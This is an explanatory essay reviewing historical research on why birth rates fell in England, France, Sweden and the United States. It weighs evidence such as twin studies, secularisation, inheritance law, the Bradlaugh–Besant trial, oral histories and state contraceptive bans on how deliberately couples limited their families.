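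The second finding depends on how one accounts for differences in fecundity, the physical ability to have children. Couples who conceive easily reach large families sooner, so a simple comparison between couples can make it look as if having many children speeds up conception. Cinnirella and colleagues therefore compared each mother with herself at different points in her marriage. They found that a mother with six or more surviving children was only 6 per cent as likely to conceive at any given moment as she had been with one.

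Clark and Cummins replied in 2019 that the method had created this result. A woman's number of children goes up with each birth, and she is least likely to conceive again just afterward. They simulated women whose chance of a birth did not depend on how many children they had, applied the same method, and again found what looked like strong birth control. The original model also implied that women were about seven times as fecund at 40 as in their early twenties, which is biologically impossible.

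Cinnirella, Klemp and Weisdorf (2019), in *Further Evidence of Within-Marriage Fertility Control in Pre-Transitional England*, stopped comparing each mother with herself and instead used the time between marriage and first birth as a rough measure of how easily a couple conceived. With this method, each further surviving child lowered the chance of another birth by about 2.5 per cent. In a different model, which allowed for unobserved differences between families, the figure was 7 or 8 per cent. They regard the existence of birth control as "incontestable", but these effects are tiny compared with the original one and vary with the method.

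Twins can help settle how large the effect was. If mothers had slowed their childbearing as sharply as the 2017 estimates implied, a twin birth would have led to few or no extra births, but it led to about one. The smaller effects are harder to rule out. In England, a twin birth left a family with about 0.45 more surviving children than a single birth would have. If a couple had three more births ahead of them, a fall of 2.5 to 8 per cent for each extra surviving child would reduce that number by only about 0.03 to 0.11, too little to detect in the English twin data.

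The finding about wages has held up better. When real wages rose by one standard deviation, the next conception came about 10 per cent sooner, but the timing of the last birth did not change. Clark and Cummins suggest that badly fed women may have conceived less easily. Cinnirella and colleagues found that the link remained when they allowed for temperatures and death rates, which are rough guides to bad harvests and disease. They also found that wages mattered more in families with more surviving children, and took this as a sign that couples chose when to conceive. It could be, but a mother with more children to feed may also have gone hungrier in a bad year.

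### Choosing a pace without choosing a total

The twin study and the lottery can both be right if couples chose how quickly to have children, not how many. The results appear to conflict because we might expect couples who adjusted to an early marriage to adjust to an extra baby too. Henderson's model assumes that a couple settle on a level of effort when they marry and keep to it. A woman who marries at 22 instead of 25 might decide to have children more slowly, for the sake of her health and her babies'. If she then has twins, she carries on at the same pace and ends up with one extra child. She doesn't need to have a number in mind, so van de Walle could also be right.

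It would be a little strange for a couple to plan over a whole marriage but not adjust after having twins. Perhaps Raine's pupils belonged to a minority of planners, which would be consistent with the English twin data, or perhaps the lottery result would shrink in a larger sample. The twin evidence deserves more weight because it comes from thousands of families in three countries. It suggests that most couples probably had no target number of children, but it is compatible with a good deal of looser birth control.

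Southern Sweden seems to have had this mixture. Tommy Bengtsson and Martin Dribe found that couples there put off births when food prices rose between 1766 and 1864, but did not adjust to the number of children they already had. Many couples apparently began to limit the size of their families only after generations of timing births this way. In *The historical fertility transition at the micro level*, which covers 1815 to 1939, they found a pattern consistent with new ideas about family limitation spreading from the elite to other groups. Falling child mortality and women's paid work fitted the pattern less well.

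## France from about 1760: fewer births without new contraceptives

Birth rates in France began to fall about a century before those in the rest of Europe, when the country was still poor and rural. *The Cultural Origins of the Demographic Transition in France* (Blanc, 2026) attributes the early start to secularisation, meaning the Catholic Church's loss of influence over people's lives. The paper's 2023 version dates the start to about 1760. Over about the next forty years, the average number of children per woman fell from 4.5 to 3.5, while in England it was almost six.

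Some common explanations for falling birth rates do not fit France. In 1750, its literacy rate was half that of England, and its income per head did not reach England's 1750 level until 1850. About half of French children died before the age of five, and child mortality stayed high until the mid-nineteenth century, so better child survival does not explain why parents had fewer babies.

*France's baby bust*, in Works in Progress, reports that almost one in 25 people on Earth was French in 1700, and fewer than one in 100 is today. Blanc calculates that there would now be more than 250 million French people if France's population had grown as fast as England's since 1750. The comparison with England is only a crude guide to divergence from fitness, because an industrialising England may have been able to support growth that rural France could not.

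### Withdrawal and the Church

Condoms of linen or animal gut existed, and Casanova reported using them, but they were expensive and uncommon. French couples relied mainly on withdrawal. In 1778 Jean-Baptiste Moheau, an early writer on population, complained that even villagers were now cheating nature with "fatal secrets unknown to any animal but man".

Withdrawal was hardly a secret by then, since libertine novels often alluded to it. But after the Council of Trent (1545–63), Catholic teaching put more weight on procreation as the purpose of marriage, and clergy taught that a husband who withdrew sinned, so a devout couple could know how to avoid a pregnancy and still feel unable to do it.

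Withdrawal requires a decision every time a couple has sex, at the moment when the desire to continue is strongest, so couples who relied on it were clearly practising deliberate birth control.

### Priests who refused the oath

Wills from Provence give some idea of how quickly the Church lost influence. The historian Michel Vovelle found that 13 per cent opened in secular language in the 1690s, and more than 80 per cent by the eve of the Revolution. Some of the increase may reflect changes in notaries' wording, but people also left less money to the Church and asked for fewer masses for their souls.

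In 1790 the revolutionary assembly passed a law requiring clergy to swear loyalty to the state. Historians call those who refused "refractory". To compare attachment to the Church across the whole country, Blanc used the share of clergy in each district who were refractory in 1791. This measure is based on priests rather than their parishioners, but places where more priests refused also had higher Easter attendance in 1966.

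Births fell later where more priests had refused the oath. Across 85 *départements* (the administrative divisions of France), a refusal rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with a delay of about ten years. Literacy, population density and urbanisation had no clear relationship with when births fell.

These dates come from censuses, which began too late to capture the start of the decline. For earlier years, Blanc used family trees posted on geni.com, mostly by people who had traced their ancestors through parish registers. Amateur genealogists tend to record their great-grandparents but not their great-grandparents' siblings, which makes every family look as if it had one child. Blanc therefore kept only people with a larger family recorded somewhere in the four preceding generations. This left 31,553 people, about a tenth of the original sample. Their family sizes closely match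 the French censuses once those begin. The family trees also match eighteenth-century records in England, where good figures go back further.

The table gives the estimated difference in children per person between a district where every priest refused the oath and one where none did.

| Comparison | Extra children where every priest refused |
|---|---|
| All districts, 1760–1919 | 0.83 |
| Within the same *département* and decade, 1760–1919 | 1.29 |
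| All periods compared: 1680–1759 | 0.18 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Children of internal migrants, by the parents' home district | 0.75 |

If devout regions had always had larger families, the difference should have existed before 1760, but Blanc found little sign of it. The margin of error for that earlier period is wide enough to include a difference of a whole child. Still, the increase in the difference after 1760 is about twice its standard error, so it is unlikely to be pure chance.

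The test on migrants addresses another possibility, that local laws or farming conditions made people both less religious and less fertile. Blanc compared people who were born in the same district, and so grew up under the same local conditions, but whose parents came from different districts. Those whose parents came from more devout districts had more children. The parents must have brought something with them, possibly religious belief, but people from devout regions such as Brittany also brought their own language and family customs. With only 1,438 people in the comparison, these influences are hard to separate.

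Blanc points out that an effect of about one child is roughly the size of the whole decline in the late eighteenth century. However, that figure compares districts at opposite extremes, and France as a whole did not move from one to the other. Blanc assumes that no priest would have sworn such an oath before secularisation. If, for illustration, half of them still refused in 1791, the country had moved halfway, and secularisation would account for about half a child, which is still a large effect for one cause.

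### Whether couples already wanted fewer children

Blanc suggests that before secularisation, people had more children than they wanted because the Church hindered birth control, and that they could have the number they preferred once its influence weakened. The main evidence is that the link between refractory clergy and the date of the decline was about twice as strong in *départements* with population density one standard deviation above average. Couples in crowded places presumably had more reason to want small families, so they limited births more once the Church had less influence.

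If this is right, people wanted fewer children before they were free to act on that wish, and conscious choice was the only one of Coale's three conditions that was missing. Deliberate birth control would then account for nearly all of the decline, but the decline would have begun with a change in what people thought was permissible rather than a new ability to plan.

The evidence for this reading is somewhat weak. Blanc found no similar pattern for urbanisation, and acknowledges that the density result may reflect overpopulation. People who drifted away from the Church may also have come to want fewer children because they heard less often that a large family was a blessing. Both explanations predict the same number of births in the registers, and no surveys recorded how many children eighteenth-century villagers wanted.

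### The inheritance law of 1793

There is better evidence from after the Revolution that couples thought about how many children to have. Before 1793, inheritance customs in some parts of France let parents leave the farm to one child, while in others parents had to divide it. The revolutionaries imposed equal division among all children, including daughters, throughout France. In the nineteenth century, the social scientist Frédéric Le Play blamed these laws for destroying France's large traditional families.

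Gay, Gobbi and Goñi (2026), in *Revolutionary Transition*, tested Le Play's idea and estimated that the inheritance reforms reduced completed fertility by 0.5 children per woman. According to Gay and colleagues' 2023 working paper, they mapped the old customs and compared places where the law changed with places that already divided inheritances equally. Within each group, they compared women who were still of childbearing age in 1793 with women who were already too old to have children. Most of the Revolution's other changes affected both groups of places.

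The main records came from 39 villages. Women who had finished having children before 1793 had an average of 2.9 children who survived to age six where parents could choose a single heir, and 2.2 where they could not. Both averages had been falling slowly and in parallel. The gap had disappeared among women born after 1790, who spent their whole fertile lives under the new law. Family trees from far more places gave similar results.

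Gay and colleagues think land was the main reason births fell. A farm just big enough to feed one family cannot feed four families if four heirs split it. Extra children do not cause this problem when one child inherits the whole farm. Parents who had to divide their land therefore had a reason to have fewer children.

A rule about who inherits the farm could hardly have changed people's desire for sex. Couples who had fewer children because of it were planning explicitly, comparing family sizes by what would happen decades later. The law also makes a fairly clean test because few people seem to have expected it. Of 571 lists of grievances from 1789 that one historian examined, only 8 mentioned inheritance.

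Some of the effect may have come about in other ways. Daughters who could expect a share of the land had less need to marry early, and later marriage means fewer births. The proportion of women with no surviving child also rose by around 7 or 8 percentage points over a full 25 years of exposure to the law. Parents who feared dividing the farm would still have wanted one heir, so perhaps some stopped having children early and then lost the ones they had.

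Births were already falling before the reforms, so the reforms can't have started the decline, and Gay and colleagues do not suggest that they did. Their estimate of half a child can't safely be added to Blanc's, because they counted surviving children and Blanc counted all births recorded in the family trees. *Family Institutions and the Global Fertility Transition* (Gobbi, Hannusch and Rossi, 2025) offers one way to combine the two causes, a model in which customs and beliefs set a minimum family size and the cost of children affects births only above that minimum. In this account, secularisation and equal inheritance lowered the minimum in France, and industrialisation later gave couples a reason to have even fewer children.

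### Across the language border

Researchers on Coale's Princeton European Fertility Project argued that small families spread from France mainly between places with related languages and cultures. In Belgium, the demographer Ron Lesthaeghe matched 70 French-speaking villages with economically similar Dutch-speaking neighbours. Births fell first in the French-speaking village in 62 of the 70 pairs, and about 20 years earlier on average.

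In *Fertility and Modernity*, Spolaore and Wacziarg (2021) extended the comparison to regions across Europe between 1830 and 1970, measuring how distant each region's language was from French. Births fell earlier where the language was closer to French, even after they allowed for differences in economic conditions. Barcelona and Bilbao had almost the same literacy rate in 1880, but the decline began in 1865 in Barcelona, where people spoke Catalan, a language related to French. It began in 1925 in Bilbao, in the Basque Country, whose language is unrelated to French.

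Spolaore and Wacziarg interpret language as a temporary barrier to new information and attitudes, because every region in their data eventually had small families. They also found lower fertility in places with more education, lower infant mortality and more city-dwellers. In their model, couples start having fewer children only once they have a reason to and local norms have changed.

The apparent effect of language may partly reflect religion. Blanc found that, within France, greater linguistic distance from standard French predicted a later fertility decline, but not after adjusting for refractory clergy and other local characteristics. Brittany, where births fell very late, was strongly Catholic and also had its own Celtic language. Gobbi and colleagues report that secularisation went with lower fertility in Belgium too, so the paired villages on either side of the border may have differed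 in how secular they were as well as in language.

All this work depends heavily on the Princeton project's index of marital fertility:

*I*<sub>g</sub> = *B* / Σ(*M*<sub>j</sub> × *G*<sub>j</sub>)

Here *B* is the number of births to married women in a year, *M*<sub>j</sub> is the number of married women in age group *j*, and *G*<sub>j</sub> is the Hutterite birth rate in that age group. The index is 1 if married women have as many births as Hutterites would, and was typically about two-thirds before the decline. Researchers usually date the start of a decline to when the index has fallen by 10 per cent.

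Guinnane objects that the index does not perform as the project claimed in tests on simulated populations. One problem is that it can miss small groups who limited their families early. If one couple in seven halved their births and the rest changed nothing, the index would fall by only 7 per cent, and the decline would not yet seem to have started.

Guinnane rejects the claim, drawn from the Princeton results, that births began to fall almost everywhere in Europe at once. Some researchers had used this claim to argue that no economic cause could have acted so quickly on such different places. But France is an obvious exception, and studies of smaller areas often find earlier declines than the national figures do. In five of fourteen German villages, for example, couples who married between 1800 and 1824 were already limiting births to a significant degree.

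The criticism weakens the evidence on language less. If the index registers declines late, it should do so on both sides of a border, so the order of the declines may be right even if the dates are wrong. The criticism also applies to Blanc's comparison of *départements*, which uses the same index, but not to the results from family trees.

### What French couples were aiming for

The French decline shows that births can fall without modern contraceptives. Couples reduced their births by about a fifth in forty years with a method known since antiquity. Gobbi and colleagues note that births began to fall across the Western world before modern contraception arrived.

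It is much less clear whether the first couples to have smaller families were aiming for a particular number of children. In Blanc's family trees, the gaps between births hardly changed while the time from first birth to last became shorter, which suggests that couples stopped having children earlier. But the family trees extend into the twentieth century, so this pattern may have become common only after the decline was well under way. In French villages before 1789, having twins still added about one child to a couple's total, as it would if most couples had no target.

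Blanc's account can explain some of that, because a couple who wanted four children but thought withdrawal a sin would also have kept having children after twins. It works less well for couples who were already using withdrawal by the 1770s. Some may have planned a family of three or four, while others only wanted to avoid another baby that year.

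## England and Wales, 1877 to 1950: how deliberate the decline was

Births began to fall more than a century later in England than in France, so some people who had kept their families small before the pill were still alive in the 1990s, and historians could ask them how they had done it.

English women born in 1830 had about five children on average, and those born in 1900 had about two, according to Henderson. Lower child mortality explains only part of this decline. *Cultural Causes of the Nineteenth-Century Fertility Decline* estimates that a typical family completed in the 1860s had about five children, of whom 3.5 lived long enough to start families. A couple with two children would fall short of 3.5 even if both survived.

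### Rubber contraceptives came too late

Births in some Lancashire towns nearly halved between 1880 and 1910, according to a London Review of Books review of two oral histories. Mechanical methods of contraception became common only later in the twentieth century. Manufacturers had been making condoms, caps and diaphragms from vulcanised rubber since the middle of the nineteenth century. But *Fertility and Contraception during the Demographic Transition* (Szreter, Nye and van Poppel, 2003) notes that they were crude until the 1880s and that better, cheaper latex versions arrived only after 1929. Campaigners for birth control in the 1920s and 1930s nonetheless generally assumed that new inventions had made small families possible.

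Szreter and colleagues found that many couples elsewhere in Europe also relied on withdrawal, as the French had, along with abstinence and abortion. Norway, the Netherlands and Belgium passed laws against displaying and selling contraceptives, and births kept falling. Dutch doctors avoided discussing contraception in public but had some of the smallest families in the country.

Couples could have used withdrawal a century earlier, so its availability doesn't explain why births fell when they did.

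### The Bradlaugh–Besant trial

The birth rate in England and Wales turned sharply downwards in 1877, in every region and in both town and country. In *Culture and the Historical Fertility Transition*, Beach and Hanlon (2021) argue that a gradual rise in the value of education or a slow spread of ideas would not easily produce such a sudden change. They suggest that a court case triggered it.

In 1832 an American doctor, Charles Knowlton, wrote *The Fruits of Philosophy*, which defended the right to limit one's family and described some ways of doing it. The book sold in small numbers in England for four decades without trouble. Then a Bristol bookseller allegedly added obscene pictures, and the authorities prosecuted him and the publisher. Charles Bradlaugh and Annie Besant, two secularist campaigners, saw an opportunity, so they printed a new edition and told the police when and where they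 would sell it.

The first hearing, in April 1877, reportedly drew a crowd of 20,000. The main trial in June lasted five days and gave the pair a national audience for their argument that smaller families would relieve poverty. The Solicitor-General replied that preventing conception was against the laws of God and man. The jury found the pair guilty, and the court sentenced each to six months in prison and a £200 fine. They won an appeal on a technicality in 1878.

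Beach and Hanlon searched the British Library's digitised newspapers and found nearly 1,200 articles from 1877 that mention Bradlaugh or Besant, but almost none from the previous seven years. The newspapers debated whether married couples had a moral right to choose the size of their families, but never described contraceptive methods. Readers could find those in pamphlets, though these were not always reliable. Besant's book, which had sold 175,000 copies by 1891, recommended the sponge and withdrawal but gave wrong advice about the safest days for sex.

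### British families and their neighbours abroad

If the trial changed people's minds in England, it should also have affected people of British descent elsewhere who followed English news. Beach and Hanlon compared them with neighbours of other European origins in Canada, the United States and South Africa. Both groups lived under the same laws and in the same local economy. The estimated effect is

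(British births after 1877 − British births before) − (neighbours' births after − neighbours' births before)

so anything that changed births equally in both groups cancels out.

| Place | Comparison | Estimated change in births per 1,000 women a year |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, by county | Entirely British-origin county against entirely French-origin county | −16 to −18 (12–13 per cent) |
| Canada, by woman | British-origin women against other women in the same county | −5 (4 per cent) |
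| United States | Married daughters of British immigrants against those of other European immigrants | −2.5 to −3.1 |
| South Africa | Districts with more British-origin white residents against those with more Afrikaners | A fall, of a size that depends somewhat on the method |

Before 1877, births were at least as common in mostly British Ontario and Nova Scotia as in mostly French Quebec, but a gap opened in the late 1870s. The estimate for women in the same county is smaller, partly because it misses children who lived apart from their mothers, and perhaps because some French-speaking families copied their British neighbours. The estimate hardly changed when Beach and Hanlon adjusted for the women's ages and the household's occupation.

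English-language newspapers in Canada reported the trial. Beach and Hanlon found no mention of it in Quebec's French-language newspapers, though they covered Bradlaugh's later fight to take a seat in Parliament.

### Whether the trial was the cause

The timing alone does not prove that the trial caused the decline. People of British descent shared books, letters and relatives, so any other change in British opinion in the late 1870s could have produced the same pattern. The Canadian figures also come from counting children of different ages in censuses, which dates the start of the decline only roughly. They would look much the same if births had started to fall a year or two after the trial.

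Beach and Hanlon therefore looked for places where people had read more about the trial. Among 98 districts outside London, they compared those where a new local newspaper opened between 1875 and 1877, in time to cover the trial, with those where one opened between 1878 and 1880, after most of the reporting was over. Where the newspaper opened in time, births fell by an extra 2.7 per 1,000 women a year (standard error 0.9), or roughly 2 per cent of the birth rate. Before the trial, births in the two groups had followed similar trends. When Beach and Hanlon repeated the comparison around other years from 1872 to 1882, new newspapers made a clear difference only around 1877 and 1878.

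This is much better evidence than the date of the decline, but it assumes that new newspapers affected births only by reporting the trial and its consequences, which nobody can test. The estimate also can't be scaled up to the whole country, because people in the comparison districts had heard of the trial too. Beach and Hanlon call the trial a "plausible catalyst" and accept that some other event might soon have had the same effect.

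Even a large effect would leave most of the long decline unexplained. If English couples had cut their births by 12 or 13 per cent, as in the comparison of Canadian counties, the average would have fallen from five children to about 4.4, a fifth of the way to two. Some of the effect came from fewer or later marriages. Marriages fell by just over 2 per cent in the districts where a newspaper opened in time, which could account for at most 30 to 40 per cent of the effect on births. The rest must have come from married couples having fewer children.

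Beach and Hanlon favour an explanation close to Blanc's for France, in which couples already had economic reasons to want fewer children and the trial weakened a norm that had held them back. The historian Simon Szreter describes one of those reasons in an article from the University of Cambridge. Good jobs required an expensive education, and parents could save money by having three or four children instead of six or seven. A couple who reasoned this way were explicitly planning the size of their family, but a man who read about the trial and decided that withdrawal wasn't wicked could start using it without having a number of children in mind.

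### What couples told interviewers

The historian Kate Fisher interviewed elderly people about how they had used birth control between 1925 and 1950, and found much less calculation than studies of the decline usually assume. *Uncertain Aims and Tacit Negotiation* (Fisher 2000) describes a "vague and haphazard" approach. Couples used different methods at different times, with varying determination and often with very little discussion. They had no explicit aims for family size, but still had small families.

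Fisher's later book draws on 193 people, mostly working-class, from Oxford, South Wales, Blackburn and Hertfordshire. Most were born between 1900 and 1930 and had their children between 1920 and 1950. *Courtship, birth control and sexuality in two contrasting communities in England 1930-1950* (Szreter and Fisher, 2001) describes a project in Blackburn, a Lancashire mill town, and in suburban Hertfordshire. Szreter and Fisher recorded 241 hours of conversation in 66 interviews with 74 people.

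Three-quarters of the people in Oxford, Blackburn and South Wales had used withdrawal, as had almost half of those in Hertfordshire. Most had also tried condoms, though often only briefly. The London Review of Books gives some of their reasons for using withdrawal. Condoms were expensive and uncomfortable, and women found it embarrassing to have a cap fitted. Withdrawal was private and needed no preparation. It sometimes failed, but that mattered less to couples who expected to have some children anyway.

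The couples who spoke to Fisher wanted perhaps two to four children, instead of the six or ten their mothers and grandmothers had, and they had more or less as many as they wanted. But they told Fisher that it "didn't do" to plan babies, and that each one had been a "nice surprise". They had compared contraceptive methods and could explain why they preferred one, but were much vaguer about how many children they had been aiming for.

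### Having less sex

Some couples also had less sex. *Personal reflections on new book, Sex before the Sexual Revolution* (Szreter and Fisher) reports that almost half of the interviewees said they had abstained to avoid a pregnancy during at least part of their marriage. Nearly all of them also used other methods, either at the same time or at other times. People had very different ideas of restraint. "Mary", from Blackburn, thought that people who didn't want a family should learn to behave themselves, but she and her husband had sex once or twice a week and used withdrawal.

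Couples did not always abstain by agreement. *We weren't the sort that wanted intimacy every night* (Szreter and Fisher, 2010) reports that working-class couples feared pregnancy and disliked every method on offer, which put them off sex. Middle-class wives knew more about contraception and were more likely to discuss it with their husbands early in the marriage. But these couples also disagreed more about which method to use, and some stopped having sex as a result.

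Many of these couples also had less sex, which counts against the idea that contraception simply let people have sex without babies. At least some of the time, their wish to avoid another child was stronger than their sex drive.

### Whether the interviews understate planning

The interviewees were describing things they had done half a century earlier, so faulty memory could have biased their answers in either direction. They may have forgotten plans, especially ones that worked without much trouble. They may also have remembered their lives as more planned than they were. Sear, Lawson and colleagues (2016) warn in *Understanding variation in human fertility* that people's conscious reasons may be rationalisations of what they have already done. For example, a mother of two may come to believe that she always wanted two.

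Reticence probably makes planning look rarer than it was. Fisher came to think some of the women "practised ignorance", because a decent wife was not supposed to know much about sex. Many disliked caps because putting one in beforehand implied they were inviting sex. They had fewer qualms about trying to bring on a late period with gin or hot baths, which dealt only with the consequences of sex. A woman who thought it improper to plan babies had a reason to tell an interviewer that she never did. Szreter and Fisher tried to overcome this reticence by visiting many people several times, and found that people revealed more as they came to trust the interviewer.

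Husbands may also have had plans that they never mentioned to their wives. "Vera", from Blackburn, realised only later that her husband had withdrawn because he didn't want children. A historian who spoke only to the wife could easily miss such a plan. The problem is reduced because men made up 35 per cent of the interviewees in Blackburn and half of those in Hertfordshire, and talked about sex more freely than the women did. Sear and colleagues cite Fisher's work as evidence that couples did not deliberate *jointly*, which is a safer conclusion than that nobody deliberated. Their conclusion applies less to the middle class, since most middle-class interviewees recalled choosing a method together at the start of their marriage.

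In both Blackburn and Hertfordshire, couples who married between the wars typically had one or two children, but haphazard behaviour could produce something similar without a shared target. If births came at random and averaged two per couple, the standard formula for random events (the Poisson distribution) gives 54 per cent of couples one or two children, 14 per cent none and 32 per cent three or more. The national average would be steadier than the family sizes of individual couples, because chance differences between millions of couples mostly cancel out. Unusually tight clustering around one family size would be better evidence of a target, but 66 interviews are too few to measure that well.

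The interviewees also married near the end of the decline. By the 1930s a couple could have a small family by doing what their friends did, whereas couples in the 1880s had to depart from custom to have one and may have thought harder about it. Szreter and Fisher infer that withdrawal and abstinence were even more common in that earlier generation, because there were fewer alternatives, but they have no first-hand accounts from it.

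### Sear's doubt about conscious thought

Rebecca Sear, an evolutionary demographer, raises a more general doubt. In *Evolutionary Contributions to the Study of Human Fertility* (2015), she refers to "the very big assumption that human behaviour is driven by conscious thought". She is replying to critics who reject evolutionary explanations because people plainly aren't trying to spread their genes. Other species reproduce successfully without any such conscious aim, so she argues that humans could too. She describes evolutionary researchers as typically agnostic about how far conscious thought drives behaviour. She isn't claiming that couples don't consciously decide how many children to have, and she offers no evidence here about how they came to have small families.

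Sear and colleagues address that question more directly, and call the evidence mixed. People have used contraception and abortion throughout recorded history, so they must sometimes have wanted to control births. The anthropologist Caroline Bledsoe found that couples in the Gambia thought actively about how to space their births. Against this, Sear and colleagues cite Fisher's interviews, along with estimates that nearly half of pregnancies in Europe and the United States are unplanned. Those estimates are weaker evidence than they seem, because a couple can have a clear aim and still fail to achieve it.

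Withdrawal required a decision, so it is hard to argue that these English couples avoided births without thinking. It is much more plausible that they never thought about how many children to have in total.

### Avoiding the next birth

Births can fall a long way even if couples think only about the next one. Suppose a couple have 15 fertile years of marriage, or 180 months. Each birth takes up about 15 months, counting the pregnancy and the infertile period after it. If they do nothing to avoid a pregnancy, they then wait another 10 months on average before conceiving again. If they lower the monthly chance of conception by a fraction *c*, the average wait grows to 10/(1 − *c*) months, so

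births ≈ 180 / [15 + 10/(1 − *c*)]

| Reduction in the monthly chance of conception | Average months between births | Births in 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 7.2 |
| 50% | 35 | 5.1 |
| 80% | 65 | 2.8 |
| 90% | 115 | 1.6 |

The inputs are only illustrative, but in every row after the first the couple are trying not to have a baby just now, however many children they already have. If couples went from halving the chance of conception to reducing it by about 87 per cent, the average number of births would fall from five to two. They could do this by using withdrawal more consistently, having less sex, or both.

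Real couples probably became more careful as their families grew. Parents of three in a small house might mind an accidental pregnancy much more than parents of one. Their final family size would then look chosen in advance, although they had decided about one birth at a time. *Agency in Fertility Decisions in Western Europe During the Demographic Transition* followed couples over time and found that their later births depended on the number and sex of their surviving children. These couples were clearly responding to the family they had, but they need not have settled on a number when they married.

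Some of this counts as explicit planning. A couple were planning if they wanted to put off a baby and chose withdrawal after comparing it with condoms, even if they looked only a year or two ahead. A husband who withdrew on some nights and didn't bother on others was practising deliberate birth control, but hardly planning.

Nobody interviewed couples in the 1880s, but there is some evidence that they too were delaying births, not just stopping at a chosen number. Campop (2024), a Cambridge population history research group, plotted births in England by the mother's age. Between 1881 and 1911 the curve fell each decade, but its shape changed little. Stopping alone would have cut births most steeply among older women, as in Sweden after 1900. But later marriage could also have lowered births among younger women, so the curve is only weak evidence that married couples were delaying births.

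## The United States and Romania: laws that opened or closed access to birth control

When a government suddenly bans or permits a method of birth control, people have little time to change their minds about how many children they want. A sudden change in births therefore mostly reflects a change in their ability to prevent them. The United States and Romania both changed their laws in this way in the 1960s. By then, American families had already been shrinking for about a century without modern contraceptives.

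### American families before the pill

White American women's birth rate fell from 7.04 in 1800 to 3.56 in 1900, but the early figures rest on census counts, and historians disagree about when the decline began. Bailey and Hershbein (2015), in *U.S. Fertility Rates and Childbearing, 1800 to 2010*, describe new estimates by J. David Hacker, in which the rate was still 6.95 in 1843 and most of the fall came after the Civil War. Guinnane replies that Hacker's methods are also fragile. By either account, births had been falling for decades before death rates began to improve in the 1890s, so better child survival did not start the decline.

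David and Sanderson (1986), in *Rudimentary Contraceptive Methods and the American Transition to Marital Fertility Control, 1855-1915*, used census data to estimate what share of native-born white couples had prevented at least one birth. The share was 35 per cent among couples who married in the early 1860s, 57 per cent among those who married in the late 1880s and 76 per cent among those who married in the early 1910s. In the first half of this period, couples who limited births also had smaller and smaller families. In the second half, their average family size hardly changed, and almost all of the further decline in fertility came from more couples limiting births. Among couples who did so, women who had married in their twenties in the late 1880s averaged 3.2 children.

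In the early 1890s Clelia Mosher began asking married women detailed questions about sex, contraception and childbearing. David and Sanderson conclude from the answers that couples combined unreliable contraceptives with a good deal of sexual restraint, much like the English couples who abstained and used withdrawal. They also started early in marriage because they knew their methods might fail, which suggests they were thinking further ahead than the next birth. But Mosher's group was small and mostly urban middle class, and David and Sanderson found that very few couples in the rural South were limiting births at the time of the Civil War.

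Abortion was another option, but states increasingly restricted it during the century. Lahey (2014), in *Birthing a Nation*, compared births as these laws came in and estimated that they raised the birth rate by 4 to 15 per cent. Lahey and Wanamaker (2025), in *Effects of Restrictive Abortion Legislation on Cohort Mortality*, found birth rates more than 5 per cent higher under the restrictions. They also found that children in these larger cohorts died of infectious disease more often in their first ten years, so the laws added fewer surviving children than births.

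These laws made birth control harder to get while the national birth rate fell by half, so easier access to abortion can't explain the decline. Changes in the value of children probably explain more of it. Farmland grew expensive and young people increasingly left for jobs in the cities, so parents could count less on their children's labour or on their support in old age. Bailey and Hershbein also note that birth rates rose after emancipation among southern white households that had owned a few slaves, when they needed more family labour on their farms.

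From the mid-1920s, clinics inspired by the campaigner Margaret Sanger made contraceptives easier to get. The economist Michael Grimm and colleagues estimate that the clinics accounted for only 5.0 to 7.8 per cent of the decline in births up to 1940.

### The baby boom ended before the pill arrived

American women born around 1910 averaged 2.3 children, and two-thirds of those who married had two or fewer. Women born around 1930 averaged 3.3. They still knew how to avoid births, but they married earlier, fewer stayed childless, and more had large families. Economists have proposed several causes, including household appliances that made raising children less work. But the Old Order Amish, who strictly limit their use of such appliances, had a baby boom at about the same time.

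Birth rates in the United States peaked in 1957. That year the Food and Drug Administration approved Enovid, which later became the first contraceptive pill, but only to regulate periods. It did not approve Enovid as a contraceptive until 1960. Doctors and the public already knew that the drug prevented pregnancy, so a few women may have used it as a contraceptive before then. Still, birth rates began to fall before the pill was widely used.

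Researchers long disagreed about the pill's later effect on births. In 1975 the demographer Charles Westoff attributed the entire fall in births within marriage during the 1960s to better birth control. The economist Gary Becker thought the pill had probably not been a major cause, since births had also fallen steeply in the 1920s without it. Simply comparing women who used the pill with women who didn't would not settle the matter, because women who wanted fewer children were more likely to take it.

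### Comstock laws and Griswold v. Connecticut

Some old obscenity laws provided a better test. In 1873 Congress passed the Comstock Act, which outlawed sending contraceptives, or information about them, between states. Most states then passed similar laws, with wording that varied haphazardly. Bailey (2009), in *Momma's Got the Pill*, found that 24 states had banned the sale of contraceptives. Some of these states, including New York, exempted doctors. The bans did not simply track conservative opinion, since California had one and was also among the first states to repeal its ban on abortion.

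For decades these laws made little practical difference, because people could buy condoms at petrol stations or by post. The pill was harder to get illegally, because it required a prescription, and doctors and pharmacists risked losing their licences. Women also had no way of checking what was in a black-market pill, whereas they could inspect a condom.

In 1961 Estelle Griswold and C. Lee Buxton opened a family planning clinic in Connecticut, which banned even the use of contraceptives. Police raided the clinic after nine days. The resulting case, *Griswold v. Connecticut*, reached the Supreme Court, which struck down the ban for married couples in 1965. Other states soon repealed or amended their own laws.

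Bailey compared states that banned contraceptive sales, without an exemption for doctors, with other states in the same region. In surveys of married white women, those in states with bans were 25 to 30 per cent less likely to have used the pill by 1965. They were no less likely to have used other contraceptives, which suggests that they were just as keen to avoid births. By 1970 the difference in pill use had almost disappeared.

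Births followed the same pattern. The gap in birth rates between states with and without bans barely changed from 1951 to 1957. By 1965 it had widened by about 8 births a year per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44, and it narrowed again after the Griswold decision. Bailey estimates that without the bans, births to married women could have been 8 per cent lower in the states that had them and 4 per cent lower in the country as a whole. Another cause could explain this pattern only if it raised births in just these states at this time and then faded after 1965, which is possible but unlikely.

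### The pill's share of the fall

The comparison between states measures what happened when fewer women could get the pill. To estimate how much the pill contributed to the national decline, Bailey divided births into those from women who were trying to conceive and those from women who were not:

births per married woman = (*Q* × 0.85) + (1 − *Q* − *S*) × *f*

Here *Q* is the share of married women trying to conceive, 0.85 is their chance of succeeding within a year, *S* is the share who cannot conceive, and *f* is the yearly chance of a birth among the other married women. In 1955 *Q* was 5.6 per cent and *S* was 29.4 per cent. Married women had 163 births per 1,000 in the following year, which makes *f* 17.7 per cent.

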